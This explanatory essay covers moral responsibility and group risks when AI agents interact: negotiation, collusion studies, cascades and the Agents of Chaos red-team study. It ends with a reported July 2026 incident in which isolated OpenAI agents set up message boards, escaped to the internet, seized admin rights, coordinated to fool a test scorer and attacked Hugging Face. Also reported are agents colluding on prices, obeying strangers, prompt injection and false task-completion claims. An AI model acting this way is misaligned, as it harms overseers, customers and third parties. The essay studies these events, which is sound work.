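# Moral obligations that arise when intelligent robots interact, and what the interactions do to their human creators

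## Whose obligations are in question, and to whom?

When robots or software agents deal with one another, the outcome can differ from anything their makers designed. This raises moral questions about who is responsible for the outcome, what the makers owe and to whom, and whether the machines themselves can owe anything. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists work on these questions. Trading programs have reacted to each other for decades, but agents that bargain in ordinary language over real goods are much newer.

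Suppose a maker of surgical gloves and a distributor that supplies clinics each use an AI agent to bargain for them. The maker loses money below $80 a case, and the distributor makes a profit at any price under $100. Any price in between benefits both firms, and their combined gain is $20 a case. The maker's agent states its minimum of $80. The distributor's agent, instructed to get the lowest price it can, keeps asking for $75 until the time for the negotiation runs out. No human reads the exchange until the next morning. The firms are left without a contract, though both wanted one, and the clinics run short of gloves.

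The case is invented, but researchers have measured its parts. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that buy and sell consumer goods, attributes most deadlocks to buyer agents that, as in this case, kept pressing for cuts after the seller had named its lowest price. Negotiations between firms may break down less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew the likely demand for the goods and the seller did not. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. But they took about three rounds on average, where the game-theoretic benchmark needs 1.25, and when delay cost money, this slowness used up 21–34% of the largest possible joint gain. The weakest tier of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared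 with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu chose the cost of delay as a stress test and deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that firms normally put around such agents, so their figures don't measure what firms actually lose.

People have been more closely involved in the commercial deals on record. *Сбербанк представил GigaNetwork* (CNews, 2026) describes GigaNetwork, a platform run by the Russian bank Sberbank, where firms' agents look for partners and agree terms. People set the agents' goals and the limits of their authority, and check the result. *AI agents of Russia, India made cross-border deal on Sber platform* (TASS) reports that an agent for the fertiliser producer PhosAgro used the platform to buy 100 tonnes of a chemical reagent, worth about $323,000, from an Indian supplier's agent. People watched the process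 and approved the deal, according to *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (АиФ). These accounts come largely from the bank and its partners, who have a product to promote.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in an experiment with its own staff by letting agents trade without human intervention or approval. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that agents for 69 employees made 186 deals for real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic added that it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

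### Agents and how they meet

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that can perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve goals for human principals. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Today's agent is usually a language model with instructions and access to tools that let it search, run code, send messages or make payments. It chooses a step, takes in the result and chooses the next one. Strictly, a robot is an agent with a body, though older writing on the ethics of robots often uses the word for any artificial intelligent agent. Most of the evidence about interaction comes from software agents without bodies.

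Some agents meet because one firm puts them to work as a team. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of a team producing a financial report. A coordinating agent sends one agent to find news and company filings, has another extract the figures, passes these to a third that can run code, and then writes the summary itself. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Agents from different firms meet through shared technical standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol for passing messages and tasks, and increasingly in markets like the ones above. Robots with bodies can interact without exchanging messages, as when two driverless cars merging into one lane each respond to where the other moves.

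Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe that most methods for making AI safe assume a single system. They warn that knowing the properties of individual agents may not be enough to predict harmful behaviour in a group. The glove case is a small example. An agent that holds out for a low price may do well against most sellers, and an agent that refuses to sell at a loss does what any seller would want.

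### Who counts as a creator

An agent's creators are the people and firms that design, train, deploy or run it. The creators of the distributor's agent include a developer, which trained the underlying model; a deployer, the distributor itself, which put the agent to work on purchasing; and an operator, the employee who sets its limits and reads its logs. There may also be a software vendor between the developer and the deployer. The glove maker's agent has a similar set of creators, possibly including the same developer.

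Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) consider an even wider range of relevant actors in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They list individuals ranging from data scientists and safety engineers to corporate managers and public officials, and institutions including regulators and certification bodies. Regulators can also fail in their duties, but they don't create the agent in the sense used here.

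These roles need separate names because each can change the result. Liang and Xu gave all their models the same basic prompt and let copies of each model bargain with each other. On average, buyers took 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, a difference that comes from the developers. But the strongest influence on the split was how patient each agent was instructed to be, which the deployer controls. This instruction accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. Explaining why the distributor paid what it paid may therefore require examining several companies.

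### Moral agents and moral patients

"Agent" in the software sense carries no moral meaning. A moral agent is a being that can have obligations and deserve blame for breaking them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and to which they can owe something for its own sake. Most adults are both. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, mention a dog that knocks over a vase with its tail. The dog can feel pain, which on most views is enough to make it a moral patient, but nobody seriously blames it for tipping over the vase.

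Porter and colleagues report that the dominant view in philosophy denies moral agency to AI systems. Some of its supporters cite a lack of consciousness, others a lack of understanding or of the capacity to act for reasons of one's own. Porter and colleagues themselves argue that an AI system cannot choose to act differently than it does. Lauwaert and Oimann give another reason, that blame is pointless if its target cannot feel it, though they add that moral practices have changed before. The prevailing view does treat institutions as moral agents, and Porter and colleagues accept this because an institution consists of people who can choose. So on the usual view the glove maker can have obligations, but its purchasing software cannot. Whether anyone can wrong an AI system is a separate question.

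### Obligation, responsibility and liability

An obligation concerns what someone ought to do from now on. A person is responsible for something that has happened if others can rightly ask her to answer for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault, as when a manufacturer must pay for an injury from a defective product even though it took all reasonable care.

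People use "responsible" for all of these and also for causation. Lauwaert and Oimann separate the meanings with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few would condemn her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she both caused the deaths and is to blame for them. In either version, she had duties before anything went wrong, such as making sure the room was properly sealed and the tubes had no cracks.

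Porter and colleagues borrow a test for causation from legal theory, under which something is a cause of an event if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the event. Three conditions together sufficed for the glove deal to fail: one agent would not pay $80, the other would not accept less, and no person was there to intervene. Without any one of these, the other two would not have guaranteed failure, so each counts as a cause. Moral responsibility requires some causal part in what happened, even if only giving an order, so the test narrows down who could be to blame, though it does not settle who is.

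Philosophers usually hold a person blameworthy for what she caused only if she had control over what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what was likely to happen. The scientist with a fly in her eye lacked control, and she would have lacked knowledge if someone else had filled the tube with poison and labelled it "water".

The distributor's purchasing manager was asleep when the talks failed and could do nothing, but the day before she could have told the agent to call her whenever a negotiation stalled. Whether she should have thought of that depends on what she knew about such agents and what she ought to have found out before using one to buy her firm's supplies. The developer, by contrast, may know from its tests that the model tends to haggle too long, but not that it is buying gloves that night, or from whom. Porter and colleagues note that control and knowledge are harder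 to establish for the people behind AI than for the makers of ordinary tools, and some philosophers conclude that certain harms fall into a "responsibility gap", where no one can fairly be held responsible.

### Four relations

Two kinds of party, creators and agents, might owe something in the glove case, and each might owe it in two directions.

Creators may have obligations to the people their agents affect. The clinics and their patients took no part in the negotiation and agreed to nothing. If the distributor knew that they depended on the delivery, it may have had an obligation to them to test its agent against other agents before the real talks began, or to require that a person take over if the talks stalled.

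Creators may also owe things to other creators. The two firms deal with each other through their agents, and a developer's choices affect firms it has never heard of. If the agents had settled at $99, the glove maker would have taken nearly the whole gain, perhaps only because it rented the better model. In a hidden part of Project Deal, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model than others. Sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, in a market where the median price was $12, but people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. A firm cannot complain about a disadvantage it cannot see, which raises the question of whether the other firm, or the developer, ought to tell it.

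Claims about what agents owe humans can be read in two ways. "The agent should have stopped asking for $75" can mean that its creators should have built it to stop, or that the agent itself had a duty to its principal or to the clinics. Porter and colleagues allow only the first reading, because they hold that an AI system has tasks but no moral duties. Even as a task, serving a principal well is difficult. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later market in which agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat with each. When an agent in effect had to pick which of two books its person would prefer, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

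The remaining question is what agents might owe one another. The distributor's agent could have literally wronged the glove maker's agent by ignoring its stated minimum only if the first is a moral agent and the second a moral patient. Otherwise, any wrong was done by one firm to another through software. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes worse conduct in one of the more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School. An agent tried to extract private information from its opponent by prompt injection, slipping in text meant to work as a command. Citing the Financial Times, the article also reports that Anthropic is studying norms for bargaining between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. A company can write such norms as design rules without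 supposing that either agent owes the other anything.

Machine ethics, the study of how artificial agents ought to behave, long focused on one robot interacting with one human. *Rise of artificial general intelligence* still describes the task as regulating how robots treat humans and how humans treat robots. Hutan Ashrafian pointed out in 2014 that this approach leaves out how robots treat each other, and proposed a law to cover it.

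## How can agents that each behave acceptably cause harm together?

The glove negotiation failed because of how the two agents interacted, not because either had an obvious defect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to align their actions. Agents whose goals differ but overlap are in conflict, even without hostility, when they reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. The glove agents were in conflict in this sense, since a deal would have benefited both firms. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers who should compete keep their prices high together.

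More than forty researchers produced the classification, and they left out any risk that could arise in much the same way from a single AI system. They also describe conditions that can cause any of these failures, such as the spread of behaviour from agent to agent through a network.

### Miscoordination

Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. Mixing the two is deadly, and testing drivers one at a time on an empty road would not reveal the problem.

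Hammond and colleagues explain why developers can avoid this difficulty in some games but not in others. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect an agent without knowing whom it will meet. When the players share a goal, they may have many good solutions that don't fit together, and no strategy guarantees a good result with every partner.

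One experiment tested this with emergency vehicles. One copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was trained on the American practice of pulling over to the right, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. A third model described the road scene to both from pictures. Two copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each model was following a rule that is correct in one country.

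The experimenters chose two rules they knew would clash, so the 77.5% failure rate is not an estimate of what would happen on a real road. But the same mechanism could operate wherever separately trained agents meet and have no time to talk. If they can talk, a simple remedy is for one to announce what it will do and the others to adapt. Since they all have the same goal, none has a reason to mislead. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents communicate better, except when decisions must be made in a split second. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

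### Conflict

Suppose gloves are scarce and two clinics each use an agent to order them. Each agent can order what its clinic needs or hoard by ordering far more. If both order what their clinics need, each clinic does fairly well and gets 3 points. If only one hoards, its clinic gets 5 and the other clinic runs out and gets 0. If both hoard, the price rises sharply, much of the stock sits in cupboards, and each clinic gets 1. In the table, the first number in each pair is clinic A's result.

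| | B's agent orders what B needs | B's agent hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent orders what A needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's agent hoards** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hoarding is better for A whatever B's agent does. If B's agent orders modestly, hoarding gives A 5 instead of 3. If B's agent hoards, hoarding gives A 1 instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to B, so both agents hoard, and each clinic gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had ordered modestly.

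Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent malfunctioned or betrayed its clinic. An agent that had held back on its own would have left its clinic with nothing, and the clinic's manager would have had good reason to complain. The agents' loyalty to their clinics produces the result, so making them more loyal doesn't help. As Hammond and colleagues put it, aligning agents with different parties does not prevent conflict when the parties' interests diverge.

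The outcome can change if the agents meet again. Suppose each orders only what it needs until the other hoards, and from then on hoards every time. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next order relative to the current one. Restraint earns 3 every time, for a weighted total of 3/(1 − δ). Hoarding earns 5 once and 1 each time after, for a weighted total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. An agent that gives enough weight to the future therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, but only if it expects the other agent to notice hoarding and respond.

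Agents built on the same model have a less familiar reason for restraint. If A's agent and B's agent are near-copies, each might reason that the other will probably choose as it does. The realistic outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so restraint is the better choice even if they meet only once. Hammond and colleagues trace this argument to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about it, since A's choice doesn't cause B's, and it doesn't help a clinic whose agent meets a very different one.

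Experiments suggest that language models do not automatically restrain themselves. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 study by Piatti and others that put 15 models in charge of a shared lake, a common pasture and a polluting industry. Each agent could take more for itself at the risk of ruining the resource for everyone. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived only 54% of the time. In a simulation by Rivera and colleagues, language models ran eight nations. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available.

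These models are now old, and newer ones may well manage a simulated lake better. A war game with invented countries also doesn't show how a government would use an AI adviser. The studies are better evidence for the narrower claim that a model's general competence and politeness don't ensure that several copies of it won't overfish a shared lake.

Who could fix the clinics' problem depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the two clinics belonged to one hospital group, the group could cap both orders. Separate clinics would need an agreement, and on the open internet there may be nobody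 to agree with. The framework is an analysis and not an experiment, but it matters for what we can expect of a creator, because neither clinic could have got both of them to 3 by improving its own agent.

### Collusion

Now suppose the two agents work for glove sellers and choose between a high price and a low one. The payoffs can stay the same, so that both sellers earn 3 if both charge the high price, and one that undercuts the other earns 5. Repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation can again keep both at 3, but this time the clinics pay the high price. The cooperation that would have rescued the buyers is harmful among sellers because it hurts people outside the game. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

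Economists call collusion explicit if the sellers communicate and tacit if they don't. Human sellers can collude tacitly by watching each other's prices, but this is difficult, especially with more than two sellers. The worry is that pricing software might collude this way more reliably, without anyone intending it to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put this to the test with programs that learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Two sellers offered similar but not identical products, and each could choose among 15 prices. Each program kept a table with one row for every pair of prices the two might have charged last time (225 rows) and one column for every price it might charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. The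 program first chose prices at random and then, more and more often, the price with the highest estimate. After every period it revised the cell it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is again the weight on the future. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best next estimate is 5.2, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. Nothing in the formula refers to an agreement, and the programs started with no knowledge of the market.

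Each product cost 1 to supply. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a single company that owned both sellers would have charged roughly 1.9. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (what that single company would earn). Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation, with 1,000 runs of each, average profits were between 70% and 90% on this scale.

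High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program might charge too much because it has learned badly. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78, and the other program cut its own price by about 13%. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. It was milder than the permanent retaliation in the clinic example, which never appeared in the experiments. Programs without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on retaliation and weren't a mistake.

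It is unclear how well this result applies to real markets. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, although prices began to rise much earlier and software can change them far more often. The market was also very simple. The gain fell from 85% to 64% with three sellers and to 56% with four, which is still large.

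The objection about time does not apply to language models, because they are already trained when they enter the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told it to collude, or that its competitor was a computer, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices.

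Both prompts in the main experiment led to prices above the competitive level. One included a reminder not to do anything that undermined profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first prompt, sometimes above even the monopoly level, and total profits came close to the most a monopolist could have made. A shop owner who wrote the first prompt would probably see nothing wrong with it.

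To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. So the notes affect the price, and concern about price wars is part of the explanation. It may be a small part, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

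Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. Calvano and colleagues require a system of reward and punishment. Fish and colleagues count any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) follows their usage. The difference matters here because the evidence of punishment varied with the prompt. With the profitability prompt, when one agent had charged a dollar less, the other tended to charge about 10 cents less in the next period, which looks like mild retaliation. With the undercutting prompt, the response was only about 2 cents, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. Those prices were still too high for consumers, but it is less clear that a threat of retaliation kept them high.

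*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) extended the finding to language models that sold several goods and chose quantities instead of prices. The agents divided up the market, another familiar way for sellers to avoid competing. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2, when the two firms use different pricing agents, and when demand is uncertain. They add that when the company Andon Labs gave models other ways to communicate, the models used them to collude.

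All of these are simulated markets. The best-known evidence from a real one concerns German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, report that margins rose by 9% where a station had competitors and by 28% where there were exactly two stations. This is consistent with the simulations. But researchers can't tell from a rise in margins how the software produced it, and they can't force a petrol station to cut its price and then watch how the rival's program responds.

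The software in these stations was also simpler than a language model. Firms have only recently begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand platform Xianyu. They do not show that any of these firms' tools collude, and their experiments leave out most of what makes such markets complicated. The results could be quite different in a market with dozens of sellers, new competitors and customers who bargain.

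The moral difficulty is easier to see than the size of the effect. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would lead her to collude with other sellers. When they asked ChatGPT this in 2024, it replied that it would not, and that price-fixing is illegal and unethical. Several merchants could receive the same assurance, each use the model in good faith, and together overcharge their customers. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and these merchants would not have made one.

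### Cascades

Agents can also drive one another to extremes without any strategy. Hammond and colleagues recall two simple pricing programs on Amazon that in 2011 kept responding to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook, which no one bought. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a related mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using the example of a crowd that might riot. Each person joins in once enough others have, and how many is enough varies from person to person.

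The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose 100 purchasing agents buy from one glove supplier. A supplier that loses its customers may go bankrupt, so each agent has an instruction to cancel its orders once a certain number of others, its threshold, have cancelled. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one agent at each. The agent with threshold 0 cancels for a reason unrelated to the other agents, which triggers the agent with threshold 1. Those two cancellations trigger the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have cancelled and the supplier is ruined.

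If the agent with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first agent would still cancel, but every other agent would be waiting for at least two cancellations. The cascade would stop there, and the supplier would lose only one customer.

The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Someone who inspected the agents' settings, or asked how cautious they were on average, would expect the groups to behave alike. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal a difference either, because in both groups 99 of the 100 agents do nothing when no one else has cancelled.

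The outcome also depends on which agent changes. If the agent with threshold 50 had threshold 51 instead, the first 50 agents would cancel one after another, and then the cascade would stop. In general, a cascade stops at the first number n for which exactly n agents have a threshold of n or less, and the original group has no such number below 100.

Granovetter's model is a theoretical argument, not evidence about any deployed system. Real agents don't usually have fixed thresholds, and few can see what all the others are doing. The model does show that a large harm need not have a large cause, and that an agent's contribution can depend entirely on the other agents around it. A threshold of 1 was a reasonable setting for a cautious buyer. If the operator had chosen 2 for that agent, the supplier would have survived, and nobody would have known that the setting was the reason.

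Agents that run on the same model may be more exposed than agents that run on different ones, because they probably have similar thresholds. If all 100 agents waited for five cancellations, a single cancellation would trigger no others, but five at once would make all the rest cancel together and bring down the supplier. Hammond and colleagues list such uniformity as a separate risk, since copies of one model can fail in the same way at the same time.

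### Conventions

Habits can also spread through a group, and some are useful. A shared rule about which way to pull over would have prevented most of the failures in the driving experiment. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked whether language models can arrive at such rules without anyone in charge.

The experiment used a naming game. In each round, a program paired agents at random from a group of two dozen or more. Each agent chose a name from a short list, and both gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent remembered only its own last few rounds and could not see the rest of the group. Even so, the groups settled on a single name that nearly every agent used.

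Ashery and colleagues found that groups sometimes settled on certain names far more often than on others, even when individual agents had shown no preference before they began interacting. They call this a collective bias. One possible cause is that a model gives up one name slightly more readily than another after a failed match. This tendency does not show in the first round, but over many rounds it can determine which name the whole group adopts.

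They then added agents that always used a different name. Enough of these agents could overturn an established convention and convert the rest of the group. The share needed varied widely with the model and the name they were trying to displace, from a few per cent of the group to a majority. Someone who controls a small fraction of the agents in such a group might therefore be able to change how all of them behave.

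Agreeing on a meaningless name is very different from what deployed agents do. The game rewarded agents only for matching, whereas deployed agents have instructions and tasks that give them other goals. The finding about bias probably transfers best. Developers often check a model for unfair preferences by asking it questions one at a time. A model could pass such a check and still develop a preference in a group, which would matter much more if the agents were choosing which customers to serve first than if they were choosing a name.

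### Agents in a live setting

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test closer to everyday use. Six agents had their own email accounts, long-term memory and wide freedom to run commands on their own virtual machines. They ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents shared chat servers with their owners, other people and each other. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave.

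The set-up made it easy for the agents to influence one another. The system stored each agent's instructions and memories in text files and fed some of these files back to the model at every turn. An agent could edit all of its files, including its own operating instructions. A suggestion made in conversation, whether by the owner, a stranger or another agent, could therefore become a lasting part of how an agent behaved.

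Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which things went wrong. Many involve one agent and a manipulative human, as when an agent obeyed someone who wasn't its owner or gave away private information. In others, agents made matters worse for each other by spreading unsafe practices and defamatory claims among themselves. Sometimes an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't, which is especially hazardous if another agent relies on the report.

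Contact between agents did not always do harm. In one case, agents collaborated and shared what they knew. In one of the failed attacks, agents coordinated over a suspicious request, so the same communication that spread bad habits could also spread warnings.

Of all the experiments here, this one used the agents most like those people use in practice. OpenClaw is publicly available, and by the time of the study 2.6 million agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. We still can't tell from the study how often such failures happen, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They also gave the agents fewer restrictions than a careful company would.

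Humans also initiated most of what the agents did. OpenClaw can wake an agent every half hour to look for work, but these agents rarely looked for any and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Software faults may explain some of this. The agents that OpenAI was running in July 2026, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages without permission, were far more numerous and needed much less prompting.

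## What did OpenAI's agents do once they could communicate?

In July 2026, about 1,200 software agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do either. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and they broke into the company mainly to learn how to cheat on the test.

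Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the agents behaved and reasoned. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which contain each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it acts. AI agents did most of the reading, so many of the counts are estimates. OpenAI's technical report also covers the preceding months and gives the company's view of the causes.

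### From notes to a message board

On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file from a protein database and could not reach it. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, so it left the first note in an internal store of software packages that many agents used: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login to the store, so at this stage they didn't have to break in anywhere.

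Asking around for a missing file is harmless enough, and a human colleague might have done the same, but the agents soon used the notes for other purposes. OpenAI found that by 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to get onto the internet, which the company had tried to prevent. A month later, agents taking a hacking test gave themselves administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the notes, and resumed its tests on 7 July.

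Within a day, agents were writing to one another again. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that knew nothing of the earlier exchanges opened a second message board with a request for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed from traces in the store that other agents were running at the same time. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The second board became the main one, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it.

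By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, though OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

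### A test that some agents could not pass

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software with a known weakness and has to break in using only that weakness. To prove it succeeded, the agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the weaknesses can't be exploited, which the test's creators did not intend. They estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) as never solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

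Agents with impossible tasks could gain nothing from honest work, whatever software they were supposed to attack, and a way of fooling the scorer would help them all. So their interests did not conflict, unlike those of the two clinics that hoarded gloves. Their cooperation was closer to collusion, since it worked against the organisation running them.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they hesitated to use this method because a published paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because its transcript would show that it had.

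OpenAI had built no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks. Much of what they did over the following days, including the attack, was an attempt to get past the check they mistakenly expected.

### Division of labour

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent joined with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget for working on it. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the group's main coordinator. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments aimed at replacing the software under attack with an easier version, falsifying the agents' records or interfering with the scoring.

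OpenAI had given this agent no authority over the others, but while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this agent.

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and tasks. An agent could claim one as its owner, tell others to hold off, or ask for objections before it acted. In one project, a file that a team depended on disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to put files in that location. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, then announced a countdown to restoring the file. No one vetoed this, so it put its copy in place. The owner thanked the second agent when it returned.

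The rules didn't always work well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier step, heard nothing and went ahead. Another complained that someone had overwritten its files even though it had told everyone to hold off. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent them. That day, 19 agents sent 429 signed messages.

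Some habits spread by imitation, a little like the names in the naming game. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox, but no one ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main message list had grown too long. Roughly eight hours after that, other agents were copying the practice.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

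### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. One plan called for an agent to disable the software it was supposed to attack, hoping the system would load an easier version. If this failed, the agent could not get the original back. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, who looked for agents with little budget left. One volunteer was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

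On 9 July, an agent agreed to try a test that might permanently crash its system and promised to report the result, but it was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. In its chain of thought, the reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the others, and chose "sacrifice". Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment.

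Perhaps training had taught these agents to sacrifice themselves for a group. OpenAI trained the research model to work with other agents, which could have given it a general habit of helping. Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

But a much weaker motive could explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and can give it up to run an experiment that would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3. Even if it valued another agent's pass at only a hundredth of its own, it would value their gain at 0.03, which is more than its loss. The same agent would refuse if it had a 50% chance of passing, because it would then lose 0.5.

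The numbers are invented, but the recruits were mostly agents with poor prospects. One that still had a very large budget agreed only after being urged to and reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Agents with more to lose could be cautious. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment dropped its own most ambitious version minutes before submitting its work. It thought that version would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and put the risk of ruining its result at perhaps more than 20%.

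A better test of learned self-sacrifice would offer the same choice to agents with good prospects and to a version of the model that had not been trained to collaborate. Neither report describes such an experiment, and OpenAI has since locked the research model away. Words like "altruistic" in a chain of thought don't settle whether the agents had learned self-sacrifice, since a model trained on human writing would probably use them in a situation like this.

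### The attack on Hugging Face

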